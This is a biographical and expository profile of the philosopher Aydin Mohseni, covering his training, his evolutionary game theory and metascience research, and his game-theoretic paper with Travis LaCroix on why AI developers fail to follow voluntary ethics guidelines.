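# Aydin Mohseni: training, career and path to work on AI

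## Who is Aydin Mohseni, and how did he get to Carnegie Mellon?

Aydin Mohseni is a philosopher of science and an assistant professor in the Department of Philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He mainly uses game theory (the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose), decision theory (the theory of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values) and Bayesian statistics. According to his department profile, *Aydin Mohseni*, he studies how communities of scientists come to know things, and how an agent pictures the world, decides what matters to it and chooses what to do. His work on scientific communities includes the funding and reform of science, and his work on agents is especially about artificial intelligence, including how an artificial agent might learn values.

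In a 2025 interview for Carnegie Mellon University's Faculty Spotlight series, he described his work as using applied mathematics to study classical philosophical problems. He is most interested in how good practice for one inquirer differs from good practice for many. A change in method can make sense for a single study but backfire when a whole field adopts it.

Mohseni belongs to two research centers at Carnegie Mellon. The Institute for Complex Social Dynamics builds mathematical and computational models of large social systems. The university gives Twitter, criminal organizations, modern scientific practice and the French Revolution as examples, because very different systems can have similar underlying processes. It announced the institute in November 2023, with support from the Dietrich Foundation and with the philosopher Kevin Zollman, Mohseni's former master's supervisor, as director.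 The first six core members were professors of philosophy, statistics, and social and decision sciences. Mohseni was not one of them, but he was a core member by the time of the 2025 interview.

The center for Conceptual Research on Safe AI (CoRe Safe AI) works on the ideas behind AI safety. It explains why on its home page, *Conceptual Research on Safe AI*. Early safety research dealt either with existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or with abstract theories of systems that did not yet exist. Large language models then made it possible to run experiments on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. The center welcomes those experiments but warns that researchers who study only today's systems may miss problems that have yet to appear. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports the center. The home page gives no founding date. The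 computer scientist Vincent Conitzer also works at the center, which he lists among his affiliations in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, a set of lecture slides.

### Minneapolis and Pittsburgh, 2007–2015

Mohseni earned his first degree, a bachelor of fine arts in interactive media, from the Minneapolis College of Art and Design in 2007. The dates here and below come from his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), which he last updated in May of that year. He returned to the college to teach web development in the fall of 2012 and web design the following spring. He also took graduate courses at the University of Minnesota in philosophy of logic and advanced symbolic logic in 2012, and in scientific explanation, cultural evolution and the foundations of mathematical analysis in 2013. He has also lived in Morocco for two years. On his profile at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research,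 he mentions that he was a Peace Corps volunteer there but doesn't say when.

In the 2025 interview, Mohseni said that he had always wanted to understand the natural world as deeply as he could, and that this led him to the philosophy of science and eventually to mathematical modeling, which he took up as a master's student at Carnegie Mellon.

He held a scholarship there from 2013 and received his master of science in Logic, Computation, and Methodology in 2015. Zollman supervised him, according to *Aydin Mohseni*, the Center for Philosophy of Science's profile of him from a later fellowship. The department is unusual for philosophy. Carnegie Mellon University describes the department's faculty as sharing a focus on foundational, conceptual and methodological questions, and two of its logicians, Jeremy Avigad and Steve Awodey, are professors of both philosophy and mathematics. Mohseni studied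 formal logic with Avigad and game theory with Teddy Seidenfeld. He also studied undecidability and incompleteness, the limits of what formal systems can decide or prove. He went to the neighboring University of Pittsburgh for more traditional philosophy of science, taking John Norton's course there in 2014.

That year he also did two directed studies, one with Seidenfeld on the foundations of game theory and one with Zollman on evolutionary game theory. His CV lists both at Irvine, which is surely a mistake, since he had not yet moved there and both men taught at Carnegie Mellon. Evolutionary game theory became one of the two bodies of ideas that most of his later work builds on.

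### Evolutionary game theory

Evolutionary game theory drops traditional game theory's assumption that players are highly rational, with consistent preferences over every possible gamble. It studies populations in which more successful strategies spread by reproduction, learning or imitation, and individuals need not reason at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the biologist R. A. Fisher had the central idea in 1930, when he explained why males and females are about equally common even in species where most males never mate. When one sex is scarce, its members can expect more grandchildren than members of the other sex, so any imbalance tends to correct itself. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price popularized the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone follows it.

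Their example was the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent backs down, and a Dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win V or to lose C through injury, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves share the resource and get V/2 each. A population of Doves is not stable, because a single Hawk among them gets V while the Doves get V/2. Hawks take over if V is greater than C, and the population ends up mixed if V is less than C. If p is the share of Hawks, Hawks get (V − pC)/2 more than Doves on average. This difference is positive when p is below V/C and negative when p is above it, so the share of Hawks moves toward V/C. If C is four times V, for example, a quarter of the population will be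 Hawks.

The last step requires a dynamics, a rule for how the shares of strategies in a population change over time. In the best-known rule, the replicator dynamics, a strategy grows in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the population's average. For the Hawks, this gives dp/dt = p(1 − p)(V − pC)/2.

The choice of rule can change the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Situations like this, with two or more parties, are called social dilemmas. Under the replicator dynamics, cooperation dies out. But when Martin Nowak and Robert May placed the players on a grid in the early 1990s and let each one play only against its neighbors, the outcome depended on the exact payoffs. When the payoff was 2.8 for exploiting a cooperator and 1.1 for mutual cooperation, defectors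 took over. When the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was reduced to 1.2, cooperators and defectors coexisted in a repeating cycle. One of Mohseni's first journal articles, from 2019, is about such differences between dynamics.

Philosophers took up the theory because "evolution" can also be cultural, a change in beliefs and norms. They can use it to work out how people could arrive at a convention, a language or a fair way of dividing goods without an explicit agreement. Brian Skyrms, at the University of California, Irvine, has done much of that work, and Mohseni went there in 2015 for his doctorate.

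### Irvine, 2015–2021

Skyrms has degrees in economics and philosophy and has taught at Irvine since 1980. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he received the Lakatos Prize for *Evolution of the Social Contract* in 1999, the year the US National Academy of Sciences elected him a member. His later books are about the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating gives the best outcome but only if the others cooperate too, and how signals come to carry information.

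Zollman was his doctoral student. According to his entry in ExpertFile, a directory of academic experts, Zollman finished at Irvine in 2007 with a dissertation titled "Network Epistemology", which Skyrms, Kyle Stanford and Jeffrey Barrett examined. Mohseni thus went from Zollman to the people who had trained Zollman. Researchers in the two departments were also still working together. From 2010 to 2014, Simon Huttegger of Irvine led a National Science Foundation project on signaling, worth $730,000 in all, with Zollman and the biologist Carl Bergstrom. Huttegger, Skyrms and Zollman also wrote two papers together on signaling and information transfer, one in 2010 (with Rory Smead) and one in 2014.

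The teaching in Irvine's Department of Logic and Philosophy of Science fits its name. Huttegger lists courses he has taught there on set theory, inductive logic, the philosophy of biology, evolutionary game theory and learning in games. Mohseni took quantum mechanics with Barrett and two courses on Wittgenstein's philosophy of logic with Penelope Maddy, so he studied some history of philosophy, though with a focus on logic.

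He received his PhD in 2021 with a dissertation titled *Essays on the Social Epistemology of Science*. Huttegger and Cailin O'Connor co-chaired the committee, and Skyrms and Stanford were the other members. Two of the four had also examined Mohseni's teacher, Zollman, fourteen years earlier. Zollman's third examiner, Barrett, supervised a directed study with Mohseni and wrote a paper with him and Skyrms.

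Huttegger came to Irvine in 2008, after a doctorate in Salzburg, and chaired the department from 2018 to 2022. He works on probability, learning and game theory. O'Connor, then an associate professor, taught Mohseni five courses, including social epistemology of science, network epistemology and the philosophy of modeling. Her grants also paid for part of his training. He was a research assistant from 2016 to 2019 on her National Science Foundation project "Social Dynamics and Epistemic Communities", and again in 2019 on a project about consensus and the public understanding of science, which she ran with James Weatherall.

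Mohseni lists fifty graduate courses in his CV, six of which he audited. Twenty are in game and decision theory or in statistics and its philosophy, and nine more are in logic. Some were purely mathematics or statistics courses: measure theory (the general theory of size on which modern probability rests), stochastic processes, Bayesian statistics, probabilistic machine learning, and mathematical and computational biology. He chose which courses to list, and the titles don't show how advanced they were, but he knew the material well enough to help teach it. He was a teaching assistant twice for intermediate statistics, and also for game theory and macroeconomics. In the summer of 2020 he taught inductive logic as the instructor. That year he also earned a master's degree in mathematical behavioral science while working toward his doctorate.

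### Formal epistemology

His work also draws on formal epistemology, which uses mathematics, especially probability, to study knowledge and rational belief. It usually starts from the idea that belief comes in degrees, which a reasonable person can treat as probabilities and revise by Bayes' rule. The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E as P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose one in ten of the hypotheses scientists test in some field is true, and their test detects 80 percent of the true ones and wrongly passes 5 percent of the false ones. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 80 of the 100 true ones and 45 of the 900 false ones pass. Someone who sees a positive result should therefore be 64 percent confident in the hypothesis (80 out of 125), which is much less confident than the 5 percent error rate might suggest.

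Formal epistemologists study why anyone should reason this way and what happens to people who do. They have long asked whether two people who start with different opinions must come to agree as evidence accumulates. Huttegger has published on this merging of opinions and on whether Bayesian learners converge to the truth. Mohseni said in the 2025 interview that he would like Bayesian reasoning to become part of how everyone thinks, well beyond statistics and machine learning, because it joins belief and action under uncertainty in a single framework.

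All of this concerns one reasoner at a time, but scientists work in communities. They read each other's results, depend on journals, and choose problems partly based on what others are doing. The social epistemology of science is the study of how a community's organization and norms affect what it comes to know. In a later survey article, "Network Epistemology: Communication in Epistemic Communities", Zollman asked what makes some groups better than others at producing knowledge. Elsewhere he used a historical case and a formal model to show why scientists need to divide their labor among different approaches. Mohseni's dissertation is in the same field, and both halves of his training were useful there. Probability describes what a scientist should believe given the evidence, and evolutionary game theory describes how a practice spreads, or fails to spread, among scientists who copy what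 succeeds.

### Back to Pittsburgh

From 2021 to 2022, Mohseni was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science. There he studied the credibility crisis in the social and biomedical sciences, where many published findings have turned out to be unreliable, and particularly its social causes and remedies. In 2022 he became a senior fellow in the University of Pennsylvania's philosophy department. By May of that year, he had five journal articles published or accepted, including one about AI that he wrote with Travis LaCroix.

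Carnegie Mellon must have appointed Mohseni between May 2022, when his CV still listed him at Pennsylvania, and the 2025 interview, which appeared in a series on new and junior faculty. Neither the interview nor his department profile gives the year. By the time of the interview, his colleagues included Zollman and the ethicist Alex John London. London co-wrote Mohseni's 2025 paper on artificial agents that are unsure of their own values.

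## What research did he do with his mentors and collaborators?

### Chance in evolutionary models

The replicator dynamics, the rule in the Hawk-Dove example, treats a population as infinitely large, so luck averages out and the share of each strategy follows a fixed path. Real populations are finite, so a strategy can disappear through bad luck. The standard model of this is the Moran process, in which the population has a fixed size, N. At each step, one member reproduces and one dies. Fitter members are more likely to reproduce, but every member is equally likely to die.

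Mohseni's *Stochastic Stability and Disagreements between Dynamics*, published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2019, examines an apparent contradiction between two models, the replicator dynamics and the Moran process. For a large population over a limited time, the replicator dynamics describes what the Moran process does on average. Yet the two models seem to disagree about anti-coordination games, in which players do best by doing what others are not doing. Hawk-Dove is such a game when the harm from injury exceeds the value of the resource. The version of the paper in his dissertation, *Essays on the Epistemology of Science* (2021), includes a worked example.

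In the example, an A gets 1 from meeting another A and 3 from meeting a B, while a B gets 2 from meeting an A and 1 from meeting another B. If x is the share of A's, then A's get 3 − 2x on average and B's get 1 + x. A's do better than B's when x is below 2/3 and worse when it is above, so under the replicator dynamics any mixed population moves to two-thirds A's and stays there.

Consider a population of 100 individuals under the Moran process, where the game accounts for a fifth of their fitness. With 50 As, the next individual born has a 52 percent chance of being an A and the next to die has a 50 percent chance, so the number of As tends to rise. With 80 As, the chances are 79 and 80 percent, so it tends to fall. The population still tends toward two-thirds As, but only weakly, and chance eventually leaves only As or only Bs. If offspring are always the same type as their parents, the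 missing type never returns. A single A among Bs has a 16 percent chance of taking over, while a single B among As has almost none.

But if offspring sometimes mutate into the other type, no state is final, and the population keeps returning to every possible mixture. The stationary distribution is the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. This is hard to calculate for complicated games, so theorists usually use a shortcut called stochastic stability analysis. They let the mutation rate shrink toward zero and look for the states in which the population still spends some of its time. In the example, the only such state is the one with 100 As. The population can leave it only when an offspring mutates, and the average wait for that is 100 steps if 1 percent of offspring mutate and a million steps if one in a million does. As mutations become rarer, these waits take up nearly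 all of the time.

Mohseni instead calculated the stationary distribution with a mutation rate of 1 percent. It peaks at 67 As, almost exactly the mixture that the replicator dynamics predicts. He then proved that in any anti-coordination game with two strategies, the distribution peaks at a mixture whenever the mutation rate η is below one half and η(N + 2) is greater than 1 (in the example it is 1.02). In a large population, the peak lies between an even split and the mixture that the replicator dynamics predicts, and stronger selection moves it toward that mixture.

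Other theorists, including the economist Peyton Young, had explained the disagreement by time scale, arguing that the replicator dynamics might be accurate for a while but could be badly wrong about the long run. Mohseni concluded that an infinite-population model can be right about the long run too, and that the error comes from assuming that mutation vanishes. For anti-coordination games, he recommends calculating the stationary distribution from realistic values of population size, mutation and selection, or running simulations if that isn't feasible.

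Some real populations easily meet his condition. In the bacterium *E. coli*, about one newborn in 5,000 carries a mutation at a given gene, and a population can have 100 million members, which makes η(N + 2) about 20,000. Human genes mutate far too rarely to meet the condition in groups of 50 to 150, the size in which people lived for most of their history. But people copy each other's behavior much less faithfully than genes are copied. Mohseni wrote that a group of 100 would need an error rate of just over 10 percent to meet the condition, but his own formula gives about 1 percent, which makes his case stronger. His theorem locates only the peak, though. If η(N + 2) is exactly 1 and there is no selection, the population spends equal time in every state, so when selection is weak and the condition barely holds, it can spend much of its time far from the peak.

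### Minority disadvantage

Mohseni also tested on people a hypothesis that came from infinite-population models of culture. The political philosopher Justin Bruner proposed it in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (2017), where he found that a minority can end up with less simply because it is small, even if nobody is prejudiced. Suppose a tenth of a population belongs to the minority and people meet at random. Nine in ten of a minority member's meetings are with the majority, but only one in ten of a majority member's meetings are with the minority. Minority members therefore learn faster how to deal with the other group, which can hurt them in bargaining. Suppose two people divide ten coins. Each demands four, five or six, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than ten. Against people who make all three demands equally often, demanding four earns 4 coins on average,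 five earns 3.3 and six earns 2. Minority members settle on four, and majority members, who learn more slowly, then find that they can demand six. This is called the "cultural Red King" effect, after an effect in biology in which the slower-evolving species comes out ahead.

In "On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage" (2019), Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin tested the hypothesis in 14 trials with 112 participants. They divided participants into groups and had them play a bargaining game repeatedly. Members of minority groups ended up with fewer resources, and the difference was statistically significant. They concluded that this result, together with the models, gives some reason to think the effect may occur in real groups. The experiment does not show that any existing inequality arose this way, or how much group size matters compared with prejudice, power and history.

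Later work suggests that being in the minority is not always a disadvantage. In *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling* (2023), Amadae and Watts modeled bargaining with coercion and found that majorities do better when there is a lot of conflict and minorities when there is little. A seminar abstract from the Tinbergen Institute, a Dutch economics institute, describes a laboratory experiment in which minority members earned more than majority members when people competed but less when they cooperated.

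### Networks

In *Self-Assembling Networks* (2017), Barrett, Skyrms and Mohseni simulated how inquirers learn whom to consult, in groups of five and of twenty. Each inquirer had a fixed, randomly chosen probability of learning the truth by observing nature, and an urn with one ball for nature and one for each inquirer. They drew a ball, consulted that source, and added another ball of the same kind if they learned the truth. After 200 problems, with 100 rounds for each, the inquirers succeeded 76 percent of the time in groups of five and 79 percent in groups of twenty, compared with 50 percent for people working alone. The least reliable quarter succeeded 73 and 78 percent of the time, compared with the 12.5 percent they could expect alone. The most reliable quarter did slightly worse than they would have alone, with 86 and 82 percent instead of 87.5, because they spent some of their turns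 consulting others. In these simulations, an inquirer who consulted someone with the truth always learned it. When that sometimes failed, average success fell to 64 and 65 percent, and the networks typically became stars, with most inquirers consulting one or a few very reliable ones directly, because each extra link in a chain added another chance of error.

People in that model have no reason to hide what they know, but in real discussions people can face social pressure not to disagree. Mohseni and his colleague Cole Williams modeled this in *Truth and Conformity on Networks* (2019), published in *Erkenntnis* in 2020. A group wants to know which of two claims is true. In each round, one randomly chosen person receives private evidence, revises their belief by Bayes' rule and publicly declares support for one of the claims. Everyone hears the declaration, but only the person's neighbors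 in the network put pressure on them. The payoff for declaring a claim is tP + (1 − t)S, where P is the person's probability that the claim is true, S is the share of their neighbors who have declared it, and t, between 0 and 1, is how much they care about truth.

Suppose someone is 80 percent confident in a claim that all their neighbors reject. Declaring it earns 0.8t, and rejecting it earns 0.2t + (1 − t), so they declare it only if t is greater than 0.625. If their neighbors are evenly split, the social part of the payoff is the same either way, so they declare what they think is more likely however much they want to fit in.

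Listeners take this into account. They learn most from someone who contradicts all their neighbors, since that person probably has strong evidence and cares a lot about truth. But few people do that, so on average listeners learn more from people whose neighbors are evenly divided.

Mohseni and Williams simulated groups of 2 to 20 people, with 10,000 runs for each combination of settings. Stars did worst, circles, in which everyone has two neighbors, did best, and complete networks, in which everyone is everyone else's neighbor, were in between. The results differ because some networks give people divided neighbors more often than others. In a large star, nearly everyone has only one neighbor, so their neighbors cannot be divided. In a circle, a single dissenter can free both neighbors to say what they think. If a tenth of the people in a large circle dissent, about 18 percent of people have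 one neighbor who dissents and one who doesn't (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). In a complete network, everyone would face the same majority of nine to one. Complete networks are best only when the group is about evenly split.

Zollman had already found that sparse networks can help scientists for a different reason, by keeping a community from agreeing too early. Mohseni and Williams cautiously suggest that public discussion might also improve if people had fewer connections and central individuals had less influence. Their model makes the demanding assumption that listeners notice the pressure on each speaker and correct for it. They also proved that the group eventually agrees on the truth in any network, provided that evidence can be arbitrarily strong and some people care enough about truth. In *Conformity in scientific networks*, however, O'Connor and James Weatherall used a different model of conformity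 and found that a community can stay polarized.

### Scientific reform

By 2019 Mohseni was also working on metascience, the study of how science is done and how to improve it. That year he gave a talk in Munich titled "Intervention and Backfire in the Replication Crisis". According to his CV, he has also been an ambassador for the Center for Open Science, which promotes open and reproducible research.

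His paper "HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription" was a preprint by 2020, and by May 2022 a journal had asked him to revise it. HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known", means choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data and presenting it as a prediction. Mohseni thinks whether HARKing is harmful depends on how likely the hypotheses were to be true before anyone tested them. Critics object that it makes false positives more likely, since someone who tests 20 false hypotheses at the 5 percent threshold has a 64 percent chance of at least one positive result. They also object that the hypothesis was never at risk of failing, and that the researcher misrepresents where it came from. Mohseni replied that HARKing has all of these features even when it makes findings more reliable, so none of them can explain why it is harmful.

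The false discovery rate is the share of positive findings that are false. It was 36 percent in the earlier example, in which one in ten hypotheses was true. If researchers pick hypotheses at random, the rate is the same whether they pick before or after seeing the data, though HARKing gives them more findings. If they know their field so well that 90 percent of their predictions are true, the same test gives a rate of 0.7 percent for those predictions. HARKing is then much worse because it bypasses their judgment, but it is better if their judgment is worse than chance.

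Mohseni does not defend HARKing, which hides information from readers. His argument depends on measuring reliability by the false discovery rate. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whose account is one of those he criticizes, asks instead whether a test would have exposed an error if there had been one, and a low false discovery rate does not settle that question.

In 2018 more than 50 methodologists proposed lowering the usual threshold for statistical significance from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Mohseni found that this reduces false discoveries if researchers all test predictions or all engage in HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). But many may do both, testing their best idea first and searching for something else if it fails. In that case a stricter threshold can increase false discoveries, because more good ideas fail and more researchers start searching.

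This is an interventional Simpson's paradox, in which a reform makes each kind of study more reliable but the whole literature less reliable. The dissertation describes the effect without using that name. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 teams each test their best idea first, and 900 of these ideas are true. A team whose idea fails the test goes through a long list of unlikely ideas, of which one in 100 is true, until one passes. The stricter threshold reduces the share of true ideas that the test detects from 80 to 50 percent.

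| False findings | 5 percent threshold | 0.5 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Best ideas | 5 of 725 (0.7%) | fewer than 1 of 450 (0.1%) |
| Ideas from the list | 237 of 275 (86%) | 273 of 550 (50%) |
| All findings | 242 of 1,000 (24%) | 274 of 1,000 (27%) |

Both kinds of finding become more reliable, but twice as many now come from the list. The paradox also depends on teams testing ideas from the list until one passes, which takes about 100 tests on average under the stricter threshold. If every team gave up after 100, the false share would fall to 22 percent, and the reform would work. Mohseni treats it as an empirical question whether a stricter threshold would backfire in a given field. The answer depends on how common such searching is, how good researchers' judgment is, how many hypotheses are true and how powerful the tests are.

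He has also worked on how findings reach the public, including in a 2022 preprint with O'Connor and Weatherall, "The Best Paper You'll Read Today: Media Biases and the Public Understanding of Science" (PhilSci Archive, *Items where Author is "Mohseni, Aydin"*, 2025). In his CV from that May, he had listed a project with them on journalistic practice and how the public sees science.

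## How did he come to write about AI development?

Mohseni wrote his first paper about AI, *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, with the philosopher Travis LaCroix. They posted it online in June 2020, while Mohseni was a doctoral student at Irvine, and the journal *Synthese* published it in 2022. The paper is about when AI developers will follow ethical guidelines that nobody can enforce.

Mohseni and LaCroix had been students in the same department. LaCroix's 2026 CV lists a PhD there, finished in March 2020, with a dissertation on how complex signals evolve. Skyrms, Huttegger and O'Connor sat on both students' committees. According to an earlier CV (LaCroix 2019), LaCroix was also a research assistant on the same O'Connor project as Mohseni for parts of 2017 and 2018. Both list courses in set theory in 2016 and information theory in 2017.

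LaCroix had more experience with AI than Mohseni. By the end of 2018, LaCroix had taken courses in AI, reinforcement learning and deep learning, and had become a visiting researcher at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, under the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. LaCroix and Bengio then wrote a paper on learning machines and social norms. Mila describes LaCroix as using evolutionary game theory to study the evolution of language and the safety and ethics of AI. Mohseni had taken a course in probabilistic machine learning in 2017 and, according to his CV, helped run a conference on the philosophy of machine learning in 2018.

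So the subject probably came from LaCroix, though both knew the methods. Neither seems to have said publicly whose idea the paper was or why they took up AI. In his 2025 interview with Carnegie Mellon University, Mohseni said only that he had "more recently" been applying similar mathematical tools to AI.

### The problem

By the time LaCroix and Mohseni wrote, governments, companies and professional associations had published 84 documents on the ethics of AI, none of them legally binding. LaCroix and Mohseni see this as a social dilemma, because following a guideline is a burden to a developer and each would rather leave it to the others. They note that even in medicine, guidelines often fail to change what doctors do when other incentives conflict with them. This happens even with guidelines that the doctors agree with, and there was no such agreement in AI.

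Other critics had already pointed out that the documents were ineffective. LaCroix and Mohseni built an evolutionary model to find out under what conditions cooperation could spread anyway.

### The model

The model has a population of Z = 100 individuals, who can stand for researchers, laboratories or countries. They meet in random groups of N. Each starts with an endowment b and either cooperates, which costs a share c of the endowment, or defects, which costs nothing. A group succeeds if at least a fraction p* of its members cooperate. If it fails, everyone in it expects to lose a share r·m of the endowment, where r is the perceived probability that failure does harm and m is the size of the harm. The payoffs are:

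| | Group succeeds | Group fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b(1 − c) | b(1 − c − rm) |
| Defector | b | b(1 − rm) |

Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco had used a very similar game in 2011 to study climate negotiations. Two years earlier, Skyrms had worked with both of them on a related game, a stag hunt with many players.

Strategies spread by imitation, under a rule called the Fermi process. A randomly chosen individual compares payoffs with another, the role model, and copies the role model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(λ(F − R))), where F is the average payoff of the individual's own strategy and R is the average payoff of the role model's. If λ is zero, the individual copies half the time, whatever the payoffs, and the larger λ is, the more reliably people copy whoever is doing better. Occasionally, someone switches strategy at random.

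LaCroix and Mohseni found four possible outcomes. In the worst, the population always drifts toward universal defection, and in the best, which is rare, it drifts toward universal cooperation. In the other two, both universal defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors are stable, and the population spends most of its time near one or the other. To tell these two apart, they calculated the stationary distribution, as Mohseni had recommended in his 2019 paper on dynamics.

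### Why small groups do better

Within any group, defectors always do better than cooperators, because they have the same luck without making the sacrifice that cooperating requires. Cooperation can spread only because cooperators help their groups succeed, and so are more often in successful groups.

In an invented example, the endowment is 1, the cost is 0.1 and the expected loss from failure is 0.4. A group needs at least half its members to cooperate, and half the population currently cooperates.

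| Group size | Cooperators' groups that succeed | Defectors' groups that succeed | Cooperators' average payoff | Defectors' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 69% | 31% | 0.775 | 0.725 |
| 10 | 75% | 50% | 0.798 | 0.800 |
| 20 | 68% | 50% | 0.770 | 0.800 |

The difference between the two success rates is the chance that one person's choice decides whether the group succeeds. In a group of five, which needs three cooperators, that happens when exactly two of the other four cooperate, and the chance is 0.375. Cooperating pays if this chance, multiplied by r·m, is greater than c. Here 0.375 × 0.4 is 0.15, which is more than 0.1, so cooperation spreads. In a group of 20 the chance is only 0.176, which gives 0.07, and cooperation declines. (The formulas for average payoffs in the preprint's appendix omit a division by each strategy's share of the population,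 but when the shares are equal this doesn't change which strategy does better.)

The outcome also depends on how many people cooperate at the start. In groups of five, cooperation grows only when between 29 and 71 percent of the population cooperate. Below 29 percent it tends to die out, because cooperators rarely have enough partners. Above 71 percent it falls back, because most groups would succeed without one more cooperator. So universal defection and a mixture with 71 percent cooperators are both stable. In groups of 20, defection does better however many people cooperate at the start.

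LaCroix and Mohseni state that larger groups always make cooperation harder. This is generally true, but there are exceptions because the number of cooperators a group needs must be a whole number. For example, a group of three and a group of four both need two cooperators to reach half. If 30 percent of the population cooperate, one person's choice is decisive 42 percent of the time in the group of three and 44 percent in the group of four.

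### The advice

The paper ends with five practical lessons. The most obvious is to lower the cost of cooperation. In the example, halving it to 0.05 would be enough for cooperation to spread in groups of 20.

The model has no rewards or punishments, which is a large omission. A fine for defectors works like a cut in the cost of cooperating, so a fine of 0.03 would also tip the groups of 20 toward cooperation. A fine larger than the cost of cooperating would make cooperation the better choice in groups of any size. LaCroix and Mohseni mention that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, already punishes violations of its code, and that rewards seem to work better than punishments in similar dilemmas. They doubt that binding laws would solve the problem, but their model can't support that doubt because it contains no laws.

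They also recommend aiming agreements at small, independent groups, such as single laboratories or professional organizations, and making participation voluntary. If people who want to cooperate can choose each other as partners, their groups will succeed more often and others will copy them. This is plausible, and Skyrms had shown in 1994 that cooperation benefits when cooperators tend to meet each other. But groups in the model form at random, so the simulations don't test the effect of choosing partners. Voluntary membership also leaves out the developers least willing to cooperate, who may matter most.

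Another lesson is to estimate the risks accurately. People in the model respond to the risk they perceive, so if they underestimate it, they may fail to cooperate when it matters. LaCroix and Mohseni add that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, since cooperating needlessly is better than failing to cooperate when it was needed. That is true for a single decision, but it is less clear over time, because people who have heard exaggerated warnings may stop believing accurate ones. The model doesn't include this effect.

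Finally, they advise against combining many proposals in one document. A developer can't be more likely to follow every rule on a list than to follow any single one. With ten rules and an independent 90 percent chance of keeping each, a developer has about a 35 percent chance of keeping all ten. They would rather let developers sign up to one policy at a time, although developers could then choose only the policies that are easy to follow.

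All of this assumes that those who sign an agreement keep it. LaCroix and Mohseni recognized this problem and addressed it in a second project, "Cheap-Talk Declarations and the Tragedy of the AI Commons", which they presented as a poster at the Philosophy of Science Association's meeting in Baltimore in November 2021. Cheap talk is a signal that the sender gives up nothing by sending, so a developer who gains from looking responsible can send it without meaning it.

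### When one developer can harm everyone

The model's most serious limit is its assumption that a group's failure harms only its own members. This fits some problems, such as a laboratory losing its users' trust after careless work, but not an AI system that could cause damage around the world. In that case, success in small groups is much less useful.

In the example's stable mixture, with 71 percent cooperators in groups of five, about 86 percent of the groups succeed. That is a good result if each group bears its own losses. But if a failure in any of the 20 groups harms everyone, all 20 must succeed, and the chance of that is about 4 percent if the groups succeed or fail independently.

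The incentive to cooperate disappears as well. A cooperator's choice now matters only if it decides the outcome in their own group and the other 19 groups all succeed, which happens about 1 percent of the time. The expected benefit falls to about 0.005, far below the cost of 0.1. Small groups help in the original model because each one keeps the benefits of its own restraint. When the harm is global, the whole population is in effect one large group, and LaCroix and Mohseni expect voluntary cooperation to fail in that case.

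They describe the model's results as tentative hypotheses that others should combine with evidence and experiments.

### The UNESCO recommendation

LaCroix and Mohseni apply their advice to UNESCO's effort to write a global recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, began the two-year process in November 2019. Twenty-five experts, each from a different country, drafted the recommendation, and UNESCO asked the public for comments in 2020. LaCroix took part in that consultation.

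The two authors saw little reason to expect the recommendation to do much better than the 84 documents before it. They advised UNESCO to keep costs low, begin with a few modest goals, and let each country decide how to carry them out, as Canada's provinces do within a federal system. They approved of the mix of experts and the public consultation, because experts and the public may each overlook risks the other takes seriously.

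UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the recommendation in November 2021. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, was not a member at the time. The text sets out ten principles and eleven areas of policy, but it leaves countries free to decide how to apply it.

Every member joined, which at first seems to contradict the model. If 193 countries form a single group that needs half of them to cooperate, and half are doing so, the chance that one country decides the outcome is under 6 percent. With an expected loss of 0.4 from failure, cooperating would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 2.3 percent of the endowment.

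States probably joined because doing so required almost nothing of them. LaCroix and Mohseni had treated ratification as the act of cooperation, but member states adopt a UNESCO recommendation together rather than ratifying it one by one, and it doesn't bind them. The burden comes later, when a government has to regulate or a company has to change a product, and the vote doesn't show whether they will. UNESCO has since helped dozens of governments assess whether their laws, institutions and skills are ready for the recommendation. Those assessments don't measure whether developers follow it, so they can't show whether LaCroix and Mohseni's pessimism was right.

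### Norms and races

The paper is about following shared norms rather than racing to build advanced AI first. Other researchers had proposed in 2019 to study such a race with evolutionary game theory. The two problems overlap, because a developer that follows a norm may fall behind. During the 2023 debate about pausing AI experiments, Clemson News' *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* pointed out that companies that kept going could get ahead of those that stopped and still share in the benefits of safer development.

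In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, however, players give up a fixed amount by cooperating. In a race, the amount depends on what rivals do. A competitor that slows down loses little if everyone else does too, but a great deal if nobody else does. A race also has a winner, whose victory can leave the others worse off than if nobody had built anything.

Game theorists disagree about what kind of game the AI race is. The usual view, that it is a prisoner's dilemma, appears in the title of RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes this with a simple model of two rivals. In the model, the winner gains W, the loser loses W, and the winner loses control of its AI with probability q, which costs both sides D. If the other side pauses, racing is worth (1 − q)W − qD and pausing is worth nothing, so racing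 is better only if q is less than W/(W + D).

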